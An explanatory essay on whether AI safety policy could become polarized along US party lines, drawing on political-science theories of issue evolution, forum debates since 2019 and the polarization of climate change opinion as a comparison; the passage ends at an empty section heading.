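# The risk that AI safety becomes a partisan issue

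## What the worry is and what would have to be true

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. The people who do it worry most about catastrophe: a very large cyberattack, a mass-casualty weapon made with an AI system's help, or an AI system that its operators can no longer control. Since at least 2019, some of them have also worried about American party politics. They fear that one party will adopt AI safety, the other will oppose it for that reason, and laws against catastrophic risks will then fail even where few people object to their contents.

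Much of the worry is about the people, funders, organisations and administrations that took up AI safety policy before the parties had settled positions on it. Many of the people came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. The questions are whether these early entrants' ties to one party or ideology can turn the other party against AI safety as a whole, and how much harm that would do.

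Two safety rules show what is at stake. In 1966 Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, signed a law that let the federal government set safety standards for cars, and since 1968 the government has required seat belts in new cars. That requirement still stands, though Republicans have held the White House for more than half the time since. In 2023 Joe Biden, also a Democrat, signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Partisanship may explain part of that difference. The legal form also explains part of it, because Congress passed the car law and Biden issued the AI order alone.

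### Bills, vetoes and executive orders

A federal bill needs a majority in both houses of Congress, but in the Senate a minority can keep most bills from coming to a vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to proceed. Neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010, so a safety bill that every senator of one party opposes will almost always fail, whichever party has the majority. Some tax and spending measures can pass with a simple majority, but a rule for AI developers would rarely qualify. If a bill does pass, the president can veto it, and Congress can override the veto only with two-thirds of each house, which in practice also takes votes from both parties.

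These hurdles protect a law once it exists, since repealing it takes another bill. A hostile administration can enforce the law weakly but cannot cancel it. An executive order, which is an instruction from the president to federal agencies under powers the president already holds, has no such protection. Whatever its politics, a successor can revoke it with a signature and no vote in Congress. *As the US Midterms Approach* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) describes an order of December 2025 in which Trump told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. The next president could revoke that order just as quickly.

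### Terms

Polarization can mean a split among politicians or a split among voters, and one can exist without the other. Elite polarization is divergence between the parties' politicians, donors and activists. *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, by a reporter for the news outlet NOTUS, found that members' views now largely track party lines, with Democrats on the whole wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly favouring a hands-off approach. Mass polarization is divergence between the parties' voters. It would exist if most Democratic voters wanted mandatory safety tests for AI and most Republican voters did not. A June 2026 poll by the AI Policy Institute, cited in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, found negligible differences of that kind.

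The partisan gap measures mass polarization. It is the share of Democrats who give an answer minus the share of Republicans who give the same answer, in percentage points. If 80 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans favour a testing rule, the gap is 15 points, even though most people in both parties favour the rule.

A party cue is information about where a party or its leaders stand, which people use to form their own opinions. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Drive 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), Republicans have cast doubt on AI regulation "following the lead of the Trump administration." A voter who knows little about AI and adopts that doubt after hearing about it has used a party cue. A partisan marker is a position that people read as a sign of which party someone belongs to, as many Americans read face masks in 2020. When a position becomes a marker,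 holding the "wrong" view starts to bring social disapproval.

Salience is how much attention an issue gets and how much it weighs in people's votes. Sanders and Schneier expected AI to gain salience as the 2026 midterm elections approached. An issue with low salience can divide senators without most voters noticing.

### The argument in four premises

The worry comes down to a chain of four claims:

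1. People judge an unfamiliar policy partly by who backs it.
2. The first backers fix that association.
3. The association lasts.
4. A policy that people associate with one party is harder to pass or easier to undo.

Each of them can be false while the others are true.

People may judge AI rules by their content rather than by which party supports them. Someone who has lost work to software or distrusts large technology companies may have an opinion before any politician offers one. Researchers can test this by describing the same policy to randomly assigned groups, changing only the party that supports it, and comparing the answers. A large difference would support the premise that voters follow their party. It would be weaker evidence about senators, who have staff to read the bill and donors with their own views.

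The role of the first backers is harder to establish. They matter only if people notice them and if AI safety's association with a party would have developed differently without them. Few voters could name an AI safety donor. The parties also had views on regulating business long before anyone proposed to regulate AI, and the Berkman Klein Center page quotes an explanation that the parties' stances on AI reflect their historical positions on technology. If that is right, many Republicans would have resisted mandatory rules from any sponsor, and the early backers' party ties changed little. Chronology can help test this, because opposition that began before a Democratic administration took up the policy cannot be a reaction to that administration's involvement. Comparing AI safety with other issues whose first advocates came mostly from one side also helps.

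An issue's association with a party can also weaken. Trump put tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, and Biden kept most of them and raised some in 2024. A party may drop a stance when a new leader wants to, or when events make the stance awkward. Evidence of such changes would come from polls that repeat the same question over several years, and from the votes of the same legislators before and after a change of president.

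The last claim is plausible for any new federal law because of the number of votes needed in the Senate, but there are exceptions. Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, with no Republican votes for the final bill, and the law survived the Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017. The relevant evidence is which bills became law, who voted for them, and what happened to them after the other party took over.

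The consequences for advocates depend on which step in the chain fails. If people ignore who backs a policy, advocates can work with anyone willing. If the parties would have split over AI anyway, the early entrants did not cause the split, and keeping their distance from both parties would not have prevented it. They would still have to get laws through a divided Senate.

### The Andrew Yang debate

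The entrepreneur Andrew Yang ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination warning that automation was destroying jobs. *X-risk dollars → Andrew Yang?* (October 2019), a post by Michael Cohen on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the idea that donors worried about existential risk (the extinction or permanent ruin of humanity) might fund him. Cohen thought that a president who understood AI risk would be a large gain and that supporting Yang would cost little. Tom Steyer, a rival candidate, had spent $7 million on advertisements in the early primary states to great effect, and 15 percent of the vote in an Iowa caucus was enough to win delegates. There was little evidence that Yang understood the risk. One reader asked whether there was anything public beyond a tweet that followed a phone call with Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk.

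A commenter replied that the most likely very bad outcome was for AI safety to become attached to "some standard policy tug-o-war", so that most people came to see it as a dispute between Republicans and Democrats. The commenter also doubted Yang's signature claim about jobs and did not want catastrophic risk to be introduced to the public as an add-on to it. Another participant cited climate change as a technical problem that Americans had turned into a dispute between liberals and conservatives. This participant also raised a danger unrelated to parties. A president's enthusiasm would bring status and money into a young field, which might grow to a hundred or a thousand times its size, with most of the new people working on something other than the core problem.

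That participant also said the judgement would change if there were concrete, helpful things governments could do immediately. In 2019 the people in the thread could hardly name any. Cohen's critics were weighing the risk of partisanship against a very small benefit, so their conclusion does not apply unchanged to someone who has a bill ready.

Another commenter in the same thread replied that much major policy has come from partisan efforts, because a political faction brings a great deal of support. A majority can pass laws, a minority still has other tools, officials can take small bureaucratic steps, and philanthropy can carry on when the government will not, as with abortion and environmentalism. "A bipartisan idea is more agreeable," the commenter wrote, "but also more likely to be ignored." The commenter preferred neutrality, other things being equal, but did not think the case for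 it was clear enough to justify holding back. Yang also wanted to require a second person to authorise any nuclear strike, and nobody proposed withholding support from him for fear of making that idea partisan.

This is a serious reply, though its examples also count against it. Abortion and environmental campaigners have kept their organisations, money and volunteers through many hostile administrations, but they have also spent decades fighting over the same policies. How good the trade is depends on what AI safety needs. One party can provide steady funding and sympathetic officials, but a federal law usually needs support from both.

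The same commenter also thought a partisan split was unlikely, because Yang mentioned AI risk only a little and the parties had not divided even over automation, his main theme. Someone replied that automation already seemed quite polarized, but the two were using the word differently. The replier meant that people had settled into camps that could no longer reason with each other, while the commenter meant that Democrats and Republicans had taken opposing party lines, which they plainly had not done in 2019.

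A second early statement, *Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum with many of the same readers. It said that AI safety must not become polarized as climate change had, and added that this might be too obvious to need saying. The post also identified a problem that remains. Politicians attend to what voters care about, so advocates who want action need public attention, yet most issues that have public attention seem to be polarized. The only exception the post gave was social media.

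*Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy* drew comments around the time Yang left the race in February 2020, in which its author and a reader gave different accounts of how the parties would split over AI safety. The author supposed that parties tend to take opposite sides, so whichever speaks up first pushes the other away. If Yang had won the nomination, Trump might have taken the contrary position on AI and brought his voters with him. The reader thought polarization was coming anyway, unless AI safety proved easy or AI advanced too fast for politics to matter. The reader expected safety to require slowing AI development, which would cost companies and others money. They would look for allies in an existing party, since that is easier than building a coalition from nothing, and their opponents would end up in the other party. The author objected that AI companies, unlike oil companies,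 had publicly embraced many of the concerns. The reader answered that the companies had perhaps co-opted the more optimistic researchers and cowed the rest into silence.

Who speaks first is decisive on the author's account and nearly irrelevant on the reader's, so the two disagree about the second premise.

### Later versions

After governments began to act on AI, writers on the Effective Altruism Forum turned to the question of how to prevent politicization. In their fullest argument, they compare AI safety with gun control. On this account, Americans saw gun control mainly as crime prevention until the National Rifle Association's 1977 convention, when members turned the organisation from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. State laws then diverged, with some states allowing people to carry guns without a permit and others adopting stricter background checks.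 Even so, keeping guns from people under domestic-violence restraining orders has wide support in both parties. By analogy, a party that opposed AI safety in general would probably still accept some safety measures. Polarization would be a nuisance if a few narrow measures were enough, but it could be disastrous if survival required many expensive ones.

The proposed remedies are tentative. They include keeping any single group from becoming the symbolic owner of AI safety, briefing politicians of both parties, and collecting confidential incident reports from AI companies so that everyone argues from the same facts. A more awkward proposal is to stay neutral towards AI ethics, the field that deals with harms such as bias in AI models, because people associate it with the left. But Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) observe that the perceived conflict between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety"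 already affects how much people who work on AI trust one another, and they cite climate change and the coronavirus pandemic as warnings about division. Advocates who keep their distance from AI ethics to reassure conservatives may deepen that conflict.

*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* extends the advice to personal opinions. It argues that an advocate who also campaigns on immigration, the Middle East or housing uses up credibility that belongs to the whole movement, so advocates should take on only the politics that the mission needs.

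Others think such discipline will achieve little. *Twitter thread on politics of AI safety* describes Democrats and Republicans as already drifting apart over whether to prioritize safety or acceleration. Some forum commenters expect AI to be a partisan issue by 2028 whatever early safety advocates did, because in a two-party system the parties take opposing sides on any issue that gets enough public attention. They would rather keep attention low for as long as possible and pass useful bills while few voters are watching.

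*The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* recommends nearly the reverse, reviving Cohen's idea from 2019. It argues that the public is already far more concerned than optimistic about AI, so people who care about the risk should spread awareness, find a good presidential candidate and help nominate them. Because each primary belongs to one party, anyone who backs a candidate on behalf of AI safety accepts some of the danger that Cohen's critics described, unless they back one in each party.

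## Theories of how an issue becomes attached to a party

Cohen's critics in 2019 assumed that a cause takes on the politics of the people who first speak for it. Researchers disagree about how often that happens. According to some theories, voters copy politicians or defend the views of their own social group, so it matters a great deal who speaks for AI safety. According to another, organised groups decide what the parties stand for, so a company's donations matter more than an advocate's reputation.

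### Voters who follow their leaders

The usual starting point is *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, which divides opinion formation into three steps. First, people receive political messages, and those who follow the news receive more of them. Second, they accept the messages that fit their existing leanings, judging the fit largely by who is speaking. Third, when a pollster asks for their view, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind. A Republican who has recently heard three Republican senators attack AI regulation and one defend it will probably say she opposes it, without having compared any bills.

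In a model summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, support for a policy rises with people's political knowledge when leaders agree on it, and opinion polarises as knowledge rises when they disagree. Leaders first agreed and later disagreed about the Vietnam War. In 1964 the Senate authorised force by 88 votes to 2, and the House did so with no votes against. Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) recounts that over the next two years, moderately informed liberals became more favourable to the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. The highly informed had begun to hear antiwar leaders, while the others were still hearing mostly the case for war. If liberals had simply reasoned from their values to opposing the war, the two groups should have moved in the same direction.

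*Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming* (Lenz 2009) used surveys that interviewed the same people more than once to reanalyse four cases in which campaigns or news coverage had seemed to make voters give an issue more weight when judging politicians. It found little sign of that effect. Instead, some people learned from the coverage where the parties or candidates stood, and then often adopted the position of the side they already preferred.

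Voters should follow party cues most on issues where they have no settled view. The theory in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* explains abortion less well. Zaller notes that among well-informed partisans who cared strongly about it, some changed their minds but others changed parties. *Priming Predispositions and Changing Policy Positions* (2014) argues more generally that attention to an issue activates settled attitudes but changes unsettled ones. Few Americans have held a view on testing AI models for long, so party cues could have a large effect on their opinions. New Zealand's debate over changing its flag was comparable, since neither party's principles implied a particular design. The Association for Psychological Science's *Voters' Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions* reports that 30.5 percent of National Party voters and 27.5 percent of Labour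 voters moved from their earlier position towards their leader's.

On this account, an early entrant influences voters through the messages that reach them, so a little-known donor gives them no cue, while a president gives a very strong one. The account also implies that a leader can undo an issue's association with a party. Afrouzi and Arteaga tested immigration speeches by Barack Obama and Donald Trump and found that when a leader surprised his own party, the speaker's identity added to the effect of the words. A Republican president who took up AI safety might therefore change Republican voters' views quickly.

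Voters who adopt their party's position on an issue may not care much about it. Summing up Lenz's later work, Zaller writes that partisans "parrot the party line, but do not vote it." He also warns that leaders choose their positions partly by guessing what voters will punish later, so some of what looks like leadership is politicians anticipating the public. John F. Kennedy, for example, doubted that the United States could stay in Vietnam but believed that voters would not re-elect him if he let it fall to the communists.

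### Politicians divide first

Cue-taking explains how voters learn a party's position but leaves open how an issue comes to separate the parties for decades. Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, proposed a sequence:

1. Politicians of the two parties move apart on the issue.
2. Voters come to see a difference between the parties.
3. People who care about the issue begin to like one party more and the other less because of it.
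4. The parties' supporters end up with different views, as some people switch parties and new voters choose a party with the issue in mind.

Carmines and Stimson studied racial desegregation by scoring votes in Congress from 1945 to 1980 and comparing them with national surveys. Republicans in Congress were more liberal on race than Democrats at the start of the period and less liberal by the end. Senate positions began to shift in 1959. Yet in 1960, when interviewers asked which party was more likely to see that black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, 22.7 percent named the Democrats, 21.3 percent named the Republicans and 55.9 percent saw no difference. Voters' own alignment began to change around 1963. In the statistical model, changes in the Senate predicted changes among party supporters four years later, and changes in the House predicted them two years later. Seeing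 a difference between the parties had no separate effect once the model accounted for how people felt about the parties.

The split among voters kept growing in the 1970s, after racial issues had lost prominence, which supports the premise that an issue's association with a party can last without anyone renewing it.

Early entrants matter here if they change how politicians vote. The delay before voters divide by party helps advocates less than it might seem, because the senators whose votes they need are among the first to divide. Carmines and Stimson also doubt that anyone can steer the process. They argue that politicians offer the public many issues, voters ignore most of them, and which ones take hold is "almost unknowable" beforehand. If they are right, neither Cohen nor his critics could have had good grounds for a confident forecast in 2019.

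The evidence for the theory is narrow, though. Carmines and Stimson chose race because it was the issue most likely to show the pattern. We can learn from a successful case how such a change unfolds, but not how often a new issue will follow the same pattern.

### Parties as coalitions of organised interests

*A Theory of Political Parties* (2011), by Bawn, Cohen, Zaller and colleagues, argues that this sequence begins too late. It describes a party as an alliance of interest groups and activists who want particular things from government. Its example is an invented country with no parties, where shepherds want a tariff on wool, teachers want schools, clergy want limits on alcohol and coffee growers want a road. Each group is too small to count on winning alone, so they agree on a shared programme and pick a candidate who will carry it out. When the government bans alcohol sales on Sundays,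 the saloon keepers recruit the teachers and coffee growers into a rival party. After several elections, voters come to see each party's demands as naturally belonging to a single philosophy.

The groups concentrate on nominations because it is easier to put a friend in office than to convert someone already there. They also benefit from what Bawn and colleagues call the electoral blind spot, the range of policies within which voters do not notice what a party is doing. Suppose a party can nominate either a moderate, who wins with probability *p*<sub>E</sub> and is worth *U*<sub>E</sub> to its groups, or a committed candidate, who wins with probability *p*<sub>C</sub> and is worth *U*<sub>C</sub>. It should choose the moderate only if *p*<sub>C</sub>*U*<sub>C</sub> < *p*<sub>E</sub>*U*<sub>E</sub>. For instance, a hypothetical committed candidate worth 10 with a 40 percent chance of winning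 has an expected value of 4, while a moderate worth 6 with a 50 percent chance has an expected value of 3. If voters noticed the committed candidate's positions and her chance fell to 25 percent, her expected value would fall to 2.5 and the moderate would be the better choice.

Bawn and colleagues use the history of civil rights to argue against Carmines and Stimson. In 1947 Joe Martin, the Republican Speaker of the House, said his party would not pass a bill against employment discrimination because the party's industrialist donors "would stop their contributions". Meanwhile, labour unions and other liberal groups were pressing the Democrats to support civil rights. In their account, the presidential candidates' choices in 1964 confirmed a change that groups had been working towards for at least 20 years. Abortion followed a similar course. Republicans had little interest in restricting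 it in the 1960s, but religious conservatives later changed the party by taking part in its nominations.

The theory implies that the reputation of early AI safety advocates matters little unless they bring a party money, volunteers or votes. If AI companies and their investors become important to one party's nominations, its politicians will tend to resist rules that cost those companies money. Fossil-fuel interests have influenced climate policy in a similar way. Unions that fear job losses could pull the other party towards regulation. In keeping with this view, Zaller now thinks that parties get new policies mainly from interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians, rather than from experts, as his 1992 book had imagined. This should concern the AI safety movement, because its early advocates included many researchers.

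A group can stay outside the parties. Bawn and colleagues give the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC and the elderly as examples, but call non-partisanship unusual among politically active groups. They claim only that their evidence is enough to make the theory credible. Older theories give office holders the leading role, as McCarty and Schickler (2018) explain in their review of the dispute. The more independence politicians have, the more advocates can achieve by persuading individual senators.

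### Positions as signs of belonging

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people have a social reason to hold the views their group expects. A person's opinion about a disputed risk has almost no effect on the risk itself, but it can affect how friends and colleagues treat her. *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* defines identity-protective cognition as crediting and dismissing evidence in patterns that match the beliefs common in one's group. The people best at avoiding scientific misconceptions are the most polarized on such issues, because they are more skilled at defending the expected view.

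Most questions of fact do not divide people by group, but a risk can do so when a position on it acquires a social meaning, so that taking that position looks like siding with another group. Kahan (2013) describes two kinds of people who cause this. Conflict entrepreneurs profit from keeping a scientific question divisive. Careless communicators make it divisive unintentionally, by presenting evidence in a way that insults or excludes part of the audience.

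Under this theory, early advocates can do the most harm. They can make AI safety a partisan marker through how they speak and whom they associate with, even if no politician is involved and everything they say is true. If the best-known people warning about AI also tell religious conservatives that their way of life is backward, conservatives may hear a claim about cyberattacks as part of the insult. More evidence will not help much then, and neither will one Republican leader's endorsement if other conservatives still see the concern as foreign to them. Advocates would do better to have people from different communities present the risk from the beginning.

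The theory is harder to test because Zaller's model also predicts that the parties' best-informed supporters will differ most, since they hear the most cues. *Policy Polarization among Party Elites and the Significance of Political Awareness* reports that only well-informed Americans became more partisan in their opinions as politicians polarized. That finding is consistent with both theories, and with the possibility that informed people understand the policies better and disagree about them.

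### Disagreement on principle

That possibility may be enough to explain a party difference over AI, since the parties already disagreed about regulating business. Without any cue, a Republican might accept that an AI system could help someone build a weapon and still think a government agency would handle the danger badly.

A partisan gap cannot show whether people applied beliefs they already held or followed their party's leaders. A poll might find that 75 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans favour licensing AI developers. Those supporters may already have favoured regulating business and applied that belief to AI. But the same result would appear if 55 percent of each party had favoured licensing until party leaders took sides, and 20 percent of Democrats then switched to support and 15 percent of Republicans to opposition. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers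 would need to interview people before and after the leaders spoke, or run experiments that vary the party label attached to the policy.

Changes of position can also be evidence that people follow their party. Zaller shows that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the federal budget deficit very important in 2007, when George W. Bush was president. In 2011, under Obama, Republicans were more likely to say so. People applying a consistent principle about deficits would not change their answer when the presidency changed parties, although some may have been objecting to what each president spent the money on. Zaller also notes that people's views on taxes and abortion tend to go together despite having no obvious logical connection, so he thinks people take both from their party. Among the best-informed quarter of registered voters in 2008, 84 percent of those who wanted higher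 taxes on the rich also wanted few or no restrictions on abortion, compared with 27 percent of everyone else.

That argument is weaker for AI, because someone who dislikes regulation of banks and power plants has an obvious reason to dislike regulation of AI developers.

Principles and cues can also work together. Leeper and Slothuus (2016) recorded Danes' party and attitude to the European Union before a referendum campaign on joining a new European institution, then surveyed them again during the campaign. People who learned their party's position adopted it if it fitted their attitude to Europe or if they were ambivalent, but resisted it if the two conflicted. The best test in the AI dispute would therefore be to study Republicans who favour regulating large technology companies and Democrats who do not. If they followed their parties on AI anyway, the case for cue-taking would be much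 stronger.

If the parties differ mostly on principle, advocates should pay more attention to a policy's form than to who presents it. A rule that relies on courts or on buyers' own standards might divide the parties less than a new licensing agency would.

### Does attention always divide the parties?

None of the theories implies that enough attention will cause a partisan split on any issue, as the forum commenters who expect one over AI by 2028 assume. In Zaller's model, publicity makes people hear more of what politicians are already saying, so publicity for a policy that both parties support should increase support in both. Carmines and Stimson add that a split requires voters to see a difference between the parties and care about it.

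There are also counterexamples, in which some prominent issues led to bipartisan laws. The Dreier Roundtable, a blog at Claremont McKenna College, quotes the journalist David Leonhardt's list of major laws that passed with bipartisan majorities under Biden. The list includes laws on infrastructure, semiconductor chips, gun violence and same-sex marriage, and later a forced sale of TikTok. Guns and same-sex marriage had divided the parties for years.

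Attention and polarization appear linked partly because reporters cover conflict, so an issue gets more attention when the parties disagree about it. Closer attention to politicians can even help moderates. Bawn and colleagues describe a study by three of them, Martin Cohen, Hans Noel and Zaller, that compared congressional districts by how closely they matched local newspaper markets. Voters learn more about their representative where the match is close. In the study's model of the 1994 Republican landslide, Democrats with extreme voting records had a 30 percent chance of defeat in well-informed districts, compared with 3 percent for centrists.

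The claim that attention raises the risk of a partisan split is much easier to defend if it is limited to cases where one party's leader stands to gain from a bill. The political scientist Frances Lee argues that a president who champions a proposal drives the parties in Congress further apart on it, because the president's party shares the credit for a success and the other party may be hurt by it politically. If so, presidential sponsorship would be more dangerous for AI safety than news coverage in itself.

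Even if a partisan split were unavoidable, early advocates could influence when it happened, which laws passed before it, and whether the parties fought over every safety rule or only the expensive ones.

### Secret Congress

In the newsletter Slow Boring (2021), Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias apply the argument about attention to how laws get passed. They propose that Congress often acts across party lines because few people are watching, and call this the Secret Congress. Their examples, none of which became a test of party loyalty, include a rewrite of federal schools policy, a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics, new rules against money laundering and $35 billion for clean energy research. A large technology bill won 68 votes in the Senate after language about competition with China was added. Progressives disliked the language, but it made the bill easier for Republicans to support.

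Brown Political Review's *The Allure of Hidden Bipartisanship* argues that an issue becomes attached to a party through fear of giving the other side a victory. According to the article, many voters are moved more by dislike of the opposing party than by loyalty to their own. Publicity ties a bill to one party, and members of the other then risk losing a primary if they support it. Slow Boring therefore advises advocates who lack the votes to win alone to brief congressional staff, look for interested members in both parties and avoid mass campaigns. It concedes that this is awkward for organisations whose funders want visible activity.

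The examples do not establish how much obscurity helps, because they leave out the thousands of obscure bills that die in every Congress. Mild bills may also pass and attract little coverage for the same reason, which is that few people oppose them. The 2021 infrastructure law is a difficult case for the strong form of the theory, since it passed with votes from both parties even though it was a top news story, according to an article quoted by the Dreier Roundtable. The same article suggests "Shadow Congress" as a better name, since the bills are public and draw little notice partly because the president does not campaign for them.

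Low public attention may also help opponents of AI safety rules. In the coalition theory, organised interests do best when voters are not paying attention. An AI company that opposes a testing rule can also lobby quietly, and it will often have more money than the rule's supporters. Quiet advocacy seems most promising for measures that the industry accepts or does not mind much, such as funding for a government testing centre. A rule that would delay a profitable product may need public pressure to overcome company resistance, even at some risk of dividing the parties.

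### A hypothetical choice between two routes

Advocates with one bill may have to choose between a partisan route that is more likely to pass it and a cross-party route that makes it more likely to last. In a hypothetical case, the partisan route has a 50% chance of passing the law and the cross-party route has a 20% chance. Two presidential elections follow, and after each one the other party has a 40% chance of gaining the power to repeal the law. If it gains that power, it has an 80% chance of repealing a partisan law and a 10% chance of repealing a cross-party law.

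| | Partisan route | Cross-party route |
|---|---|---|
| Law passes | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Repeal after each election | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Law survives both elections | 0.68² ≈ 0.46 | 0.96² ≈ 0.92 |
| Law passes and survives | about 0.23 | about 0.18 |

The partisan route does better even though a law passed that way is about half as likely to survive. The two routes would do equally well if the cross-party route's chance of passing rose from 0.2 to about 0.25. That difference is well within the error of anyone's guess about Congress, so the result depends largely on the chances of passage.

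The time horizon matters nearly as much. If a third election is added under the same assumptions, the cross-party route leads by about 0.18 to 0.16. Someone who expects the most dangerous period to come within one presidential term should care less about durability than someone planning for decades. The other party's chance of gaining the power to repeal also matters, and the two routes are equal when it reaches about 0.5. Even if the cross-party law could never be repealed, the order would not change, because the law would still have only a 0.2 chance of passing.

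For a federal law, the Senate's 60-vote hurdle probably makes the inputs too high for both the partisan route's chance of passing and the other party's chance of gaining the power to repeal. If the other party had only a 0.05 chance of having that power after each election, the partisan route would need about a 0.21 chance of passing to equal the cross-party route's 0.2. The comparison would then depend almost entirely on which bill could pass the Senate. The original numbers better suit a state legislature, or a measure that Congress can pass and repeal by simple majority.

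The comparison also treats the bill in isolation and assumes that both routes produce an equally good law. A bitter party fight could make later safety bills less likely to pass, which would count against the partisan route. But if winning votes from both parties halved the law's value, the cross-party route would need about a 0.5 chance of passing to match the partisan one.

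## Climate change as the warning example

People who worry about the politics of AI safety cite climate change more than any other issue, because American opinion on it divided in roughly the way they fear. In Gallup's 1990 poll, Democrats, Republicans and independents worried about global warming to virtually the same degree. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) found that by 2010 the parties differed more on global warming than on any other national problem in Gallup's survey, including health care, unemployment and illegal immigration. Guber also turned answers about six environmental problems into a score from 0 to 18. In 1990 a liberal Democrat's predicted score was about 1 point higher than that of a conservative Republican of the same age, income and education. The difference was 2.1 points in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

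### How the gap opened

Gallup has asked since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The 1997 figures below come from Gallup's *Partisan Gap Global Warming Grows* (2008), and those for 2001 to 2010 come from McCright and Dunlap's *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011). The 2018 figures come from Gallup's report on that year's poll, and the 2026 figures come from its *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

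| Year | Democrats saying yes (%) | Republicans saying yes (%) | Partisan gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 46 | 47 | −1 |
| 2001 | 60 | 49 | 11 |
| 2005 | 64 | 41 | 22 |
| 2007 | 70 | 46 | 24 |
| 2008 | 76 | 42 | 33 |
| 2009 | 68 | 32 | 36 |
| 2010 | 70 | 29 | 41 |
| 2018 | 82 | 34 | 48 |
| 2026 | 82 | 28 | 54 |

(Some gaps differ by a point from the rounded percentages because they come from unrounded ones.)

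Between 1997 and 2026 the Democratic share rose by 36 points and the Republican share fell by 19, so about two thirds of the gap on this question comes from Democrats becoming more convinced. Republicans moved further than Democrats on a different question, about the cause of rising temperatures. Between 2001 and 2026, the share who mainly blamed pollution from human activities fell from 52 to 28 percent among Republicans and rose from 72 to 90 percent among Democrats. Any explanation that covers only a Republican backlash leaves out a large part of what happened.

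The gap is at least as wide on policy. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports a March 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 87 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more about climate change. Pew has asked the question for a decade, and the gap has never been below 51 points.

### From Kyoto to Bob Inglis

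In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, named after Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or require rich countries to limit emissions without requiring developing countries to do so over the same period. That December, negotiators agreed on the Kyoto Protocol, which set targets for rich countries only. Bill Clinton's administration signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

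In the year when the two parties' voters held the same view of the problem, senators of both parties were unanimous in opposing the main international remedy. But votes in Congress on the environment had long split along party lines, as Guber notes, and McCright and Dunlap date the Republican leadership's attack on climate science to the 1994 elections, when the party won control of Congress. Voters began to follow during the Kyoto debate. Guber describes surveys by Jon Krosnick and colleagues in which Democrats and Republicans began to move apart in those months, though overall opinion barely changed. Carmines and Stimson would predict this order, with politicians dividing before voters.

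Al Gore, Clinton's vice president and the losing Democratic presidential candidate in 2000, released his documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* in May 2006. He was a very partisan messenger. Three quarters of Republicans disliked him at the time, according to *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by the political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula. In 2007 he appeared in nearly a quarter of network television reports on climate change and more than half of those on Fox News.

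Yet Republican opinion on Gallup's question hardly moved at first. The share saying that the effects had begun was 45 percent in 2006, 46 percent in 2007 and 42 percent in 2008. Each poll included a few hundred Republicans, so changes of that size could be chance. The gap had already doubled between 2001 and 2005, before the film came out. If Gore caused a backlash, it was slow to appear in these answers.

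In 2008 Republican leaders were still giving mixed messages about climate change. Al Gore's organisation paid for a television advertisement in which Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House, and Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker, called for action. John McCain, the Republican presidential candidate, supported limits on emissions, and The Society Pages' *Are Warming Temperatures a Scientific Consensus or Hoax* (2016) describes his position as nearly identical to Barack Obama's. Writing for Gallup in spring 2008, Riley Dunlap wondered whether McCain's stance would influence ordinary Republicans.

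By spring 2009, the share of Republicans who believed the effects of warming had already begun had fallen by more than 10 points, the largest one-year drop in the decade. Support for climate action from John McCain, the party's presidential candidate, and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker, had not prevented it. By then McCain had lost, a Democratic president was promising climate legislation, and the country was in a deep recession. These polls cannot separate the three influences, but the timing fits Frances Lee's argument that a president's sponsorship of an issue divides the parties.

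In June 2009 the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The vote was 219 to 212, with 8 Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The Senate never voted on it, although Democrats held 60 seats for part of that Congress. A united Republican party made the bill hard to pass, but so did Democrats from states that produced coal and oil or relied on heavy industry.

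Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, voted against Waxman-Markey but proposed a carbon tax to fund a payroll tax cut. In June 2010 he lost his party's primary runoff by about 71 percent to 29. Inglis attributed the loss mainly to his position on climate. He had also supported the 2008 bank bailout and opposed the 2007 increase in troops in Iraq, so his defeat is weak evidence about the effect of his climate position alone. Other politicians could still conclude that breaking with the party on climate was dangerous. Gingrich, running for president in 2011, called his climate advertisement with Pelosi the dumbest thing he had done in years.

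### Did Democratic messengers drive Republicans away?

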